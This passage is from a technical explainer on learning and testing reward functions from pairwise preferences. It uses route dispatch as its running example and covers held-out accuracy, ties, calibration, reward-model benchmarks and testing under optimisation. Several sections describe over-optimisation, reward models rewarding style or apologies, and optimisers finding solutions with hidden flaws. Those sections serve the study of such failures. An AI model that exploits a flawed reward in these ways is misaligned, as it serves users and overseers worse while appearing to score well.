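Clustering was essential for routes. Without it, 98.3% of the pairs consisted of two solutions that would have been in the same cluster. Ties rose from 0.7% to 8.0% of answers, regret rose from 0.5% to 13.5%, and the share of satisfied users fell from 100% to 40%.

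Most of the increase in regret probably came from the 92% of answers that were not ties, because these were choices between similar solutions and gave the program little information. The program discarded the other 8%, which were ties, and selected new pairs, but losing so few answers can hardly explain such a large increase.

Real users may be harder to learn from than the simulated ones. The simulated users' true scores were weighted sums, the same form the program fitted. These users could not answer "both are bad", and they declared far fewer ties than Chatbot Arena voters do. Because the program discarded every tie, the experiment doesn't show whether modelling ties would have helped.

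### After a run of "both are bad" answers

Rejections usually reveal little about the weights. Suppose the two strongly contrasting routes are both so poor that the dispatcher rejects them 78% of the time under either set of weights. In the outside-option model, the question then provides only 22% as much information about the weights as it would if the dispatcher had to choose one of the routes.

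After several rejections in a row, the program should check whether its model predicted them. If the model gave each rejection a probability of 75%, five in a row have a probability of 24%, which is not unusual. In that case, the candidates are poor, and the program should generate better ones before asking more questions, for example by having the solver construct the best route under the current weights.

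If the program gave each rejection a probability of 29%, five in a row would have about a 1 in 500 chance. In that case the function is probably missing something, such as a limit on driving hours, so the program should ask the dispatcher what is wrong with the routes before showing more pairs.

The pool can also cause rejections. The random solutions in Defresne's pool could break some of the problem's constraints, which the simulated users ignored, but a dispatcher might well reject such solutions. Limiting the pool to valid PC configurations gave a similar regret (1.9% instead of 2.2%), but the pool took 9.5 seconds to prepare instead of 0.3. If generating a whole pool of valid solutions would take too long, the program can check just the two solutions it is about to show.

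If the dispatcher rejects the best valid routes under several plausible sets of weights, there may be no acceptable route. Suggesting the courier or asking which constraint could be relaxed is then more useful than showing another pair.

### When to stop asking

Defresne and colleagues always asked 100 questions and left a stopping rule for future work. Other researchers have proposed several:

| Stop when | Proposed or used by | Main weakness |
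|---|---|---|
| The maximum regret is below a set limit | Boutilier and colleagues | One wrong answer can rule out the true weights |
| All the most plausible weights have the same best solution | Escamocher and colleagues | They may agree too early if the user often errs |
| The expected loss is below a set limit | Escamocher and colleagues, for their Bayesian comparison | Depends on the prior and the model of the answers |
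| No question's information gain exceeds its cost | Bıyık and colleagues | Someone has to set the cost of a question in bits |

Bıyık and colleagues proved that their rule is optimal for maximising total information gained minus total cost. With a cost of 0.05 bits per question, only the strongly contrasting pair in the earlier table would be worth asking about. But under this rule, questions about the weights can continue after the best solution is clear.

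For a single user, a limit on the expected loss is easier to set because it is in the same units as the score. The program should not stop just because no single answer would change its recommendation, as the example of routes A and B shows. It is also sensible to limit the number of questions, since the user will eventually get tired.

These rules all depend on the model. In a test by Escamocher and colleagues with four measures, the method found the best option every time when 10% of answers were wrong, but 88% of the time when 25% were. They suggest requiring a solution to be best under a wider range of weights when users make more errors. That would not help if the function lacks an important measure, because the wrong solution could then be best under every set of weights.

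### The bias that adaptive selection leaves

If pairs are selected using only earlier recorded answers and the solutions' measures, the likelihood remains valid and the formula for fitting the weights stays the same. But simple averages of the answers can become misleading.

Suppose each dispatcher chooses a new route over the usual one 60% of the time. A program shows each dispatcher the pair once, and shows it again only if the new route wins. The 40% of dispatchers who reject the new route the first time give it a win rate of 0%. The others give it 100% or 50%, depending on their second answer. The average win rate is 0.6 × (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%) = 48%, so the new route appears to be worse than the usual one. The average is too low because dispatchers who reject the new route the first time never get a second chance to choose it.

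Adaptive selection also favors certain kinds of pairs. If it focuses on promising solutions, the learned function may be accurate for those and inaccurate for the rest, especially if a weighted sum is the wrong formula. The rates of ties and rejections describe only the pairs shown. Accuracy measured on those pairs can underestimate the function's accuracy on pairs in general, because the program often selects pairs whose answers it cannot predict.

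A design fixed in advance, like that of Mukherjee and colleagues, keeps the choice of pairs independent of the user's answers, but it can't focus on solutions that turn out to be promising. A reasonable compromise is to choose every fifth pair at random and label it as random in the data. A session of 50 questions then includes ten random pairs, which are too few to estimate accuracy precisely but may be enough to reveal a serious failure.

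## Testing the function on comparisons it has not seen

The first test of a learned function is whether it predicts the user's answers to held-out comparisons, which the program did not use for fitting. For a plain choice, the prediction is correct if the user picked the solution that the function scores higher. Testing on the answers used for fitting would make the function look better than it is, because the program chose the weights to match them.

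### Splitting the data

Splitting the comparisons at random can leak information from the fitting set into the test set. Suppose the user prefers one route to five others in the fitting set, and the test set compares it with a sixth. A neural network could predict the result by recognising the route as one the user often chose, without learning anything about punctuality or fuel. To prevent this, all comparisons about one problem, such as Monday's deliveries, should go into the same set, as should any comparisons that share a solution, including repeated pairs.

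*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge AI-generated video, splits its data by text prompt because the same clip can appear in several pairs. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also sets aside 13,000 comparisons whose prompts never appeared in training.

The test set should not be used to choose settings such as the regularisation penalty. With only 50 answers, a separate test set leaves few for fitting, so cross-validation uses the data better. The program divides the problems into five groups, fits the function on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested the function on every group once.

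If the program chose questions adaptively, the test should use only the pairs it drew at random, because accuracy on the adaptively chosen pairs can be lower or higher than accuracy on the whole pool.

### What 45 correct out of 50 shows

The first map-making function agreed with 45 of 50 test answers. The Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that are compatible with such a result. If p is the share of correct predictions and n is the number of comparisons, the 95% interval is

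[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Correct predictions | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

Getting nine out of ten comparisons right is enough to rule out guessing, but not to tell a fair function from an excellent one. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if the 50 pairs come from only five days.

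When two functions are tested on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree show which is better. Suppose one function gets 45 pairs right and the other gets 41, and they disagree on eight, with the first right on six and the second right on two. If the functions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Tang and colleagues used to check whether ignoring draws improved their predictions.

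### The ceiling set by the user's own inconsistency

If a user picks route A over route B 60% of the time, the best possible function predicts A every time and is right 60% of the time. If half of the test pairs are like this and the user always gives the same answer on the other half, the best possible accuracy is 80%. A function that scores 78% would then be close to that limit.

Asking about some pairs twice gives an estimate of the ceiling. If the user picks one solution with probability p and the two answers are independent, the answers match with probability

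r = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose the answers match on 82% of the repeated pairs. If all pairs are equally hard, p is 0.9 and the ceiling is 90%. But the user could be perfectly consistent on 64% of pairs and guess on the other 36%. The answers would still match 82% of the time (64% plus half of 36%), but the ceiling would be only 82%. In general, if the match rate is r, the ceiling lies between r and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2.

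The estimate of r is also subject to chance. If 41 of 50 repeated pairs match, the interval for r runs from 69% to 90%. Repeating ten pairs gives only a rough estimate, but that is enough to show whether a target of 95% makes sense.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistently people choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In their second study, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. People gave their more common answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs with an obvious answer, and 86 to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs.

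Those figures are the accuracy ceilings for a function that always predicts each person's usual answer. They are slightly too high because which answer is more common depends partly on chance. Someone who guessed 20 times would give their more common answer 59% of the time on average. The ceiling also depends on the test pairs. An accuracy of 87% would be close to the ceiling on the controversial pairs but poor on the obvious ones.

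Users who recognise a pair may simply repeat their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues therefore swapped the patients' positions and changed the order of their features when repeating a pair. A long gap between the two answers also reduces recognition, but the user's priorities may change in that time. If a function's accuracy is clearly above the ceiling, the most likely explanations are luck and leaked data.

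### Whether 70% predictions come true 70% of the time

Accuracy counts a prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. Calibration is the match between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true. To check it, one sorts the test comparisons by the probability the function gave to its favoured solution:

| Average predicted chance | Comparisons | Correct predictions expected | Correct predictions observed |
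|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 48 | 47 |
| 80% | 70 | 56 | 49 |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 40 |

This function's predictions are overconfident. When it gives a solution a 95% chance, the user picks that solution only 80% of the time. Dividing every score by 2 would turn predictions of 95% into 81% and predictions of 80% into 67%, both close to the observed rates. This would not change the ranking or the accuracy, but the divisor is another setting to choose on separate data.

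Fifty answers are too few to fill such a table. A better measure for small tests is the average logarithm of the probability the function gave to the user's actual answer. This average is −0.69 for a function that always predicts 50%, and a single wrong prediction made with 95% confidence adds −3.0 to the sum before averaging.

*RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates reward models that give a range for each score by comparing how often their predictions are confident and right with how often they are confident and wrong. This comparison matters when another program acts only on the confident predictions.

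A reward model can be overconfident about pairs that people consider tied. Zhang and colleagues tested a large public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, on pairs of AI responses. When annotators agreed on which response was better, the model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% of being the better one. When most annotators called a tie, the average was still 76%.

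### Counting ties in the test

Many tests leave out the pairs that the user called a tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give an example that shows how misleading this can be. A person and two functions score the same six items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Function 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
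| Function 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The six items make 15 pairs, of which the person ties six. Without those six, function 2 is perfect, with nine correct out of nine, and function 1 gets eight. But function 2 also invents differences among four items that the person finds equal. Deutsch and colleagues propose a measure that counts this:

tie-aware accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

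Function 1 now scores 14/15, or 93%, and function 2 scores 9/15, or 60%.

Most learned functions almost never give two solutions exactly the same score, so the test counts a tie as predicted when the gap between the scores is within a set margin. Deutsch and colleagues try every gap in the test data as the margin and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. This is fair for comparing functions if all their margins are chosen this way, but it slightly overstates how well each would do on new pairs. Tang and colleagues instead tune the margin on the first 5% of the votes and test on the rest.

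A margin may not carry over to data with a different share of ties. For one function that scores translations, Deutsch and colleagues swapped the margins tuned on 2021 and 2022 data. The swap changed accuracy by only about 2% in relative terms for English to German, but it worked badly for Chinese to English, where the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%.

Leaving out ties can also change which function scores higher. Liu and colleagues tested their model, VideoReward, and a rival, VisionReward, on GenAI-Bench, a public set of video comparisons. VideoReward was more accurate without ties (72.89% to 72.41%), but VisionReward was more accurate with them (51.56% to 49.41%). Accuracy is lower with ties partly because there are three possible answers, so it should be compared with a suitable baseline. In the English-to-German test, calling every pair a tie gave an accuracy of 53.4%, and the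 best function reached only 60.5%.

The test must also keep comparisons where the function predicts a tie. In *IsoVRBench*, a model called LiFT gave both videos the same score in 61% of pairs. Its accuracy was 19.5% with those pairs counted as errors, but would be about 50% without them. If the test skipped predicted ties, a function could raise its accuracy by declaring a tie whenever a comparison is hard.

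Tie-aware accuracy is less useful for checking a fitted tie model. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 2, a tie is never more likely than both other answers, so predicting a tie never improves expected accuracy, even though a third of pairs with equal scores will be ties. A better check is to compare the sum of the predicted tie probabilities over all test pairs with the actual number of ties.

### Scoring rejections

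The function predicts that the user will accept a solution if its score is above the acceptability threshold. Suppose the dispatcher gives a verdict on each of 100 held-out routes:

| | Dispatcher accepts | Dispatcher rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Function accepts | 54 | 12 |
| Function rejects | 6 | 28 |

Three figures summarise the table:

- Precision is the share of the function's acceptances that the dispatcher shares: 54/66, or 82%.
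- Recall is the share of the dispatcher's acceptable routes that the function accepts: 54/60, or 90%.
- The false-acceptance rate is the share of the dispatcher's rejected routes that the function accepts: 12/40, or 30%.

With a higher threshold, the function might accept only 42 of the good routes and 4 of the bad ones. Precision would rise to 91% and the false-acceptance rate would fall to 10%, but recall would drop to 70%. In Rho and Lee's simulation, raising the threshold cut the false-acceptance rate from 54.1% to 15.8%. Which threshold is better depends on whether a bad route is worse for the dispatcher than an unnecessary courier.

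Precision also depends on the share of routes that are good. If only 20 of 100 routes were good and the original function kept its recall of 90% and false-acceptance rate of 30%, it would accept 18 good routes and 24 bad ones, and its precision would fall to 43%. The test set should therefore contain good and bad solutions in the proportions expected in use.

These figures are harder to get from a single "both are bad" button. If the dispatcher rejects 29 of 100 pairs, Rho and Lee's method labels the 71 winning routes acceptable and the 58 rejected routes unacceptable, but leaves the 71 losing routes unlabelled. Precision calculated from only the labelled routes does not apply to routes in general. Asking about each route separately avoids the problem.

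### Public benchmarks for reward models

AI developers can also test a reward model on public comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few benchmarks that include ties. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. In the first five, the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

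The Ties domain has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The score depends partly on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "blue" 2.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The gap between "blue" and "brown" is 1.2 and the spread is 0.8, so the model passes both parts. If it gave "red" 5.0 instead, the spread would be 2.8 and the model would fail the second part.

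The table shows four of the leading models in the 2025 results. The last column is the average of the other five domains.

| Model | All six domains | Ties | Without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 | 84.7 |
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 80.5 | 90.6 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 | 79.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 72.9 | 79.5 |

LMUnit ranks second of the four when the Ties domain is included and last when it is left out. Some newer studies omit Ties, which affects how their results should be read. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it as unsuited to its method, keeping 1,763 of the 1,865 prompts, and *EnGRICH* (2026) also reports only the other five domains.

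Further training can make a model worse at ties. *BiArbiter* (November 2026) reports that its four-billion-parameter model scored 95.56 for staying on topic but 78.81 on Ties, where the frozen model it started from scored 87.18. The paper attributes the loss to training that sharpens the gaps between responses, which helps when there is one right answer but hurts when there are several.

These tests do not check an acceptability threshold, because their results depend only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, also checks only the order of the scores, by having the model pick the best report or rank them all.

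*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trained reward models with additional labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which should help to anchor the scores. The average over four benchmarks changed by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, but these benchmarks mostly reward correct ranking, so they could hardly detect better anchoring. One of the four, PPE Correctness, would be suitable for testing acceptance. It has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all labelled for correctness on tasks with checkable answers (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026). A developer could set one score threshold for all prompts and calculate precision and recall.

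Benchmark scores have some practical value. Across 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. Stronger optimisation can still expose failures that no fixed set of responses contains. For a single user's objective, a benchmark can at most suggest which reward model to start from, and only that user's own answers can test the learned function.

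### Reading the errors

Two functions with the same accuracy can have very different faults. Suppose each gets 38 of 50 test choices right, and we sort the 12 errors by the predicted gap in score:

| Predicted gap | Comparisons | Errors expected | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.4 | 20 | 8.0 | 8 | 4 |
| About 1.5 | 20 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| About 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |

The expected errors come from the Bradley–Terry formula. Function 1 makes its errors where the user finds the choice hard, as we would expect if the function were right and the user's answers were noisy. Function 2 makes four errors on pairs where it gave its prediction a probability of about 95%. Four such errors would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests, so the function is probably wrong about those pairs.

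The next step is to look for what the errors have in common. Suppose 15 of the 50 comparisons concern urgent deliveries, and 8 of the 12 errors are among them. Chance alone would put that many errors there only about 0.3% of the time, so the dispatcher probably weighs the measures differently when a delivery is urgent. But someone who tries 20 ways of grouping the errors should expect about one to look significant at the 5% level by luck, which is a good reason to test the pattern on new pairs.

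Accuracy well below 50% in some group of comparisons suggests a systematic error, because noise alone only pulls accuracy towards 50%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results from RM-Bench, where the worse response in each hard pair has the more attractive style. One Skywork model was right on 88.9% of the easy pairs but only 42.1% of the hard ones, so it was often rewarding style over content. A newer Skywork model was right on 97.6% of the easy pairs and 93.5% of the hard ones, so this fault is avoidable.

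A function can also have high average accuracy while lacking a measure it needs. Li and colleagues found that they could predict 74.1% of the labels in GenAI-Bench just from which of two AI systems had made each video. They therefore built pairs that differ in one property, much as the map-makers compared buildings that differed in one measure. When they cut a video into six segments and shuffled them, people always preferred the original, but the best reward model scored the original higher only 60.8% of the time. Showing the models more frames hardly helped on average. For routes, it is easy to check how well a single measure predicts the answers. If always choosing the more punctual route predicts 85% of the dispatcher's answers, an accuracy of 87% is little evidence that the function's other weights are right.

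The most direct way to tell noise from a wrong function is to ask the user again about the missed pairs. If the errors are noise, the user's second answers should match the function's predictions more than half of the time. If the user repeats the original answer on, say, nine of ten missed pairs, the function is wrong about most of them, and the user may be able to explain why. Once those answers have been used to add a measure or change the weights, the pairs are part of the fitting data, and the revised function needs a new test set.

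## Testing what the function picks when it is optimised

A function can predict held-out choices well and still give a bad solution the highest score. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the pairs used for fitting, but an optimiser searches all the solutions, and the one it finds may be unlike any the user has judged.

Suppose the dispatcher's true weights are 3, 2 and 1, but the program has learned 3, 2 and 0, so it ignores driver familiarity. In every pair the dispatcher judged, familiarity was between 0.4 and 0.5, so it changed the gap between two routes by at most 0.1. If punctuality and fuel saving alone always produce a gap larger than that, both sets of weights put every pair in the same order, and accuracy cannot tell them apart. The full set of routes also contains an old road that drivers know well and a new bypass:

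| Route | Punctuality | Fuel saving | Familiarity | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Old road | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| New bypass | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The optimiser picks the bypass, and the dispatcher loses 0.5 in true score. The loss could be larger with thousands of routes to search, because the optimiser will give up any amount of familiarity for a tiny gain in punctuality. The guarantee that Pukdee and colleagues proved for fitting covers only the kinds of pairs in the data.

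### Regret as a test

Defresne and colleagues express regret as a percentage of the best available true score. For the bypass this is 0.5/4.7, or 10.6%. But the constant in a score is arbitrary, and adding 10 to every true score would cut the percentage to 3.4% without changing anything for the dispatcher.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoid this by measuring progress from a starting point:

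share of possible improvement = (picked − start) / (best − start)

If the dispatcher currently uses route A, the bypass achieves 0.7 of a possible 1.2, or 58%. Adding a constant to the true scores or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change this percentage.

Researchers can calculate regret because they simulate the user. Nobody knows a real dispatcher's true scores or the best route by those scores, so the practical checks are for signs of regret instead.

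### Show the result beside a trusted baseline

The first step is to optimise the function and show the user the result next to a solution they already trust, such as the route drivers take now, without revealing which is which. "Both are bad" should be one of the answers, because an optimised route can beat a poor baseline and still be unacceptable.

Suppose the dispatcher does this on 20 days. They prefer the optimised route on 12 days and the usual one on 3, call it a tie on 2, and reject both on 3. If the two kinds were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the function probably improves on current practice.

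On each of the three days when the dispatcher preferred the usual route, the optimiser could have returned that route but scored it lower than the route it did return. Either the function is wrong or the dispatcher's answer was noise.

### Compare the picks of rival functions

Several functions often fit the answers about equally well. A solver can find the best solution under each function, and if these solutions differ, the program should ask the user about them.

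Weights of (3, 2, 1) give the dispatcher a 62% chance of preferring the old road to the bypass, and weights of (3, 2, 0) give a 43% chance. If the two sets are considered equally likely at first and the dispatcher picks the old road, the probability that the first set is right rises from 50% to only 59%. The program therefore needs answers about several such pairs, preferably from different days, to tell the sets apart.

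Defresne's 25 sets of weights are one source of rival functions, but when the objective is a weighted sum, all 25 converge towards the same weights if training runs long enough, so their differences disappear even where there is little data. A more deliberate method is to fix one weight at a series of values, refit the others each time, and keep every version whose log-likelihood is within about 2 of the best. With enough data, this gives roughly a 95% interval for the fixed weight.

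Pukdee and colleagues measure how far apart two functions are with the margin semi-norm, which is the average squared difference between the gaps that the two functions predict. They used it to prove that the function learned from best-against-random pairs is at most a constant divided by N − 1 away from a simpler target, so it approaches that target as N grows.

The distance depends on which pairs go into the average. For any pair, the gaps under (3, 2, 1) and (3, 2, 0) differ by the difference in familiarity. The distance is at most 0.01 over the dispatcher's held-out pairs, but 0.64 for the old road against the bypass.

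The distance between two functions can also be large when there is no regret. Optimising with weights of (6, 4, 2) always gives the same route as optimising with (3, 2, 1), but the larger weights double every difference in score between routes, so the distance between the two functions is well above zero. Comparing the resulting routes is a more direct test of regret.

### Raise the pressure in steps

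A program can test the learned function under increasingly strong optimisation by showing the dispatcher the best of 10 random routes, then the best of 100 and of 1,000, and finally the solver's optimum. The learned score rises at each step. If the dispatcher prefers the best of 100 to the best of 10 on 16 days out of 20, but the best of 1,000 to the best of 100 on only 7, approval has probably stopped rising with the score.

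Over-optimisation is AI researchers' term for a fall in the true score as optimisation continues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the user. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised against the small models and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the scores from the large model first rose and then fell.

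They measured the pressure by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised system's responses and the original system's. For the best of n responses, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. Two formulas fitted the change in true score:

best of n: d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model.

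More recent experiments show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained on medical questions to maximise a checklist-based score. Its score on a separate reference test peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while its training score kept rising to 72%.

The amount of data limits how far it is worth optimising. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain is at most proportional to the square root of K or of log(pM), whichever is smaller. K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. They recommend letting K grow with log(pM). The divergence of best-of-N is roughly log N, so the number of candidates, N, can grow about in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

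Aouad and colleagues' theory gives every response an independent true score, so a comparison provides no information about responses that weren't compared. But a weighted sum generalises to new routes, and a route planner can probably search further. In their experiment, they also found the best N by looking at the true scores, which a developer with real users cannot see.

### When more search does harm

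An imperfect function does not necessarily cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which every score is wrong by the same constant and the optimiser still picks the right solution.

Random errors make the winner disappointing before they make it bad. If true scores and errors are independent and both follow normal distributions, a solution's expected true advantage is a fixed fraction of its learned advantage:

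fraction = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the errors have half the variance of the true scores, a solution that scores 3 above average has a true score about 2 above average, but it is still the best choice. As Gao and colleagues point out, this kind of error alone cannot explain a falling true score.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what can. They assume that true scores have an upper limit and that errors are independent of them:

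| Errors | What happens to the true score as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | It approaches the upper limit |
| Laplace, where large errors are more common | It levels off below the limit |
| Heavy-tailed, where huge errors are more common still | It returns to the average of a random pick |

In the last case, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. If the errors are largest for the worst solutions, even normally distributed errors can make the top-scoring solution worse than one picked at random.

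An average over all pairs can hide this because a wide search depends on the few highest scores. When a search picks the highest-scoring of 64 responses, about half of its picks come from the top 1% of responses. Gui and colleagues therefore examined the top of the ranking directly, using 13 reward models, five tasks with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code writing, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than all 32 on average. For one model, correctness peaked at the best of 2 and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by the best of 32. For three others, correctness fell with every increase in the number of responses, by 7.6 to 17.1 points in total.

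The researchers used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. The limit improved results by 9.2 points on the six bad combinations, but by only 0.85 points across all 65. Ordinary accuracy on pairs predicted where a limit would help almost as well as their new measure did. Over-optimisation was therefore rare in this test, and good pair accuracy was evidence of safety, at least up to 32 candidates. The result does not extend to a solver that searches millions of routes.

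### Does accuracy predict the trained system?

Choosing a reward model by its accuracy would save an AI developer from training a system with each candidate. Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome, using ten reward models trained with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn stood in for the user while the other nine stood in for the learned function, giving 90 combinations. The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret.

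Malik and colleagues' benchmark predicted best-of-16 results well. They also used PPO to train language models with 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. But results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the language model being trained, even if its benchmark score was high. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

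A judge that is more accurate on fixed pairs can train a worse writer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that answer immediately. A larger model, trained on story pairs ranked by Reddit votes, stood in for the reader. The reasoning judges agreed with this model more often on fixed pairs, but the immediate judges trained the better writer in seven of eight matched settings. One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the matching writer trained by an immediate judge peaked at 961.

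The reference model answered immediately, as some of the judges did, so it may have shared some of their biases. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a smaller follow-up with another reference model was inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence that the ranking of judges can change during training, but weaker evidence that reasoning causes the change.

For personal preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the rankings of reward models on two existing benchmarks have rank correlations of only 0.03 and 0.14 with PPO results, compared with 0.37 for its own benchmark. All the coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were ranked. If there were only six, the difference between 0.14 and 0.37 would mean very little.

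Checking whether a judge's reasons are sound, as well as whether its choices are correct, may help predict the results of training. *R-Align* (2026) combines both checks in one measure, which had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one data set, whereas accuracy alone predicted them weakly.

Some failures come more from the training method than from the ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model did worse than less accurate ones when it gave a language model's responses nearly equal scores, because small differences provide a weak signal to learn from. A route solver doesn't have this problem, because it needs only the order of the scores.

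### Let the user read the weights

If the function is a weighted sum, the program can show the user the weights and ask whether they object. A dispatcher who sees a weight of 0 for familiarity may point out the mistake at once. If the function has several regions, the program should also show the user how the score changes at the boundaries between them. At one such boundary, the first map-making function scored a slightly better solution almost 7 points lower.

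Trade-offs are easier to judge than raw weights. With weights of 3 for punctuality, 2 for fuel saving and 1 for familiarity, a gain of 0.1 in punctuality offsets a loss of 0.15 in fuel saving or 0.3 in familiarity. The program can convert these amounts into minutes, litres and particular roads.

Users can also trust readable weights too much. A dispatcher might find (3, 2, 0.3) reasonable, but with those weights the bypass still beats the old road, 4.13 to 4.07. The old road wins only if the familiarity weight exceeds an eighth of the punctuality weight, here 0.375, which isn't apparent from the weights alone. Nor can users tell from the weights whether a measure is missing. They should therefore see the picks as well as the weights.

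### Look for what the measures miss

The solver can often construct several routes that have the same value on every measure as the optimal route. If the dispatcher consistently prefers one of them, the function is missing a measure, as the map-making function was missing orientation. For example, the missing measure might be whether a route passes a school at closing time. It is more useful to search for such pairs near the optimum than among random routes, because the dispatcher will receive routes near the optimum.

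The reverse test suits neural reward models, which may reward something the user doesn't care about. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A developer can add an apology to a response that needs none and see whether the score rises.

### Verifying a function with few questions

Checking a function can take far fewer questions than learning one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test for the values of a robot or other automated system. The system passes if everything that is optimal under its objective function is also optimal for the person testing it. The weights may differ, because many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour.

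For the three routes above, two questions are enough. The function must score the old road above the bypass, which requires

0.8·w₃ > 0.1·w₁

and above route A, which requires

0.4·w₂ + 0.4·w₃ > 0

Any weights that meet both conditions pick the old road. The weights (3, 2, 0) fail the first condition. The weights (6, 1, 1) meet both and cause no regret on these routes, even though they are far from the dispatcher's weights.

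The conditions must be strict. If a function gives every route a score of 0, the old road ties for best, but so does route A, and optimising the function could return either. Brown and colleagues include this requirement in their test. They also prove that if the tester can construct the test environments, observing the system in two of them is enough to verify it across an infinite family of environments.

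The proof assumes that the system always maximises one fixed reward function over known measures. A solver given a weighted sum meets this assumption, but a trained language model may behave differently outside the test. The short test also requires someone who already knows the right answers. For people who can't state their values, Brown and colleagues suggest first learning a reward function from their preferences, then generating the test from it. Any mistake in the learned function carries over to the test, so the test is better for checking many systems against one well-tested function than for checking the function itself.

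### What approval cannot show

Users can only object to flaws they notice. A dispatcher may approve a route without knowing that one of its bridges is too weak for a loaded van, and a reader may approve code that fails on unusual inputs. The harder the optimiser searches, the more likely it is to find solutions that look good but have hidden flaws, because the score does not penalise those flaws. The over-optimisation experiments above used reference models, checklists or known answers in place of people, so they do not show how often real users would notice the decline.

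It helps to ask the user again after they have seen the consequences. The dispatcher can judge a route before the van leaves and again when it returns, with the actual arrival times and fuel use shown. If approval is much higher before the trip than after it, the earlier answers are a poor basis for fitting the function. For specialised work, a second expert or an automatic test can look for flaws that the user would miss.

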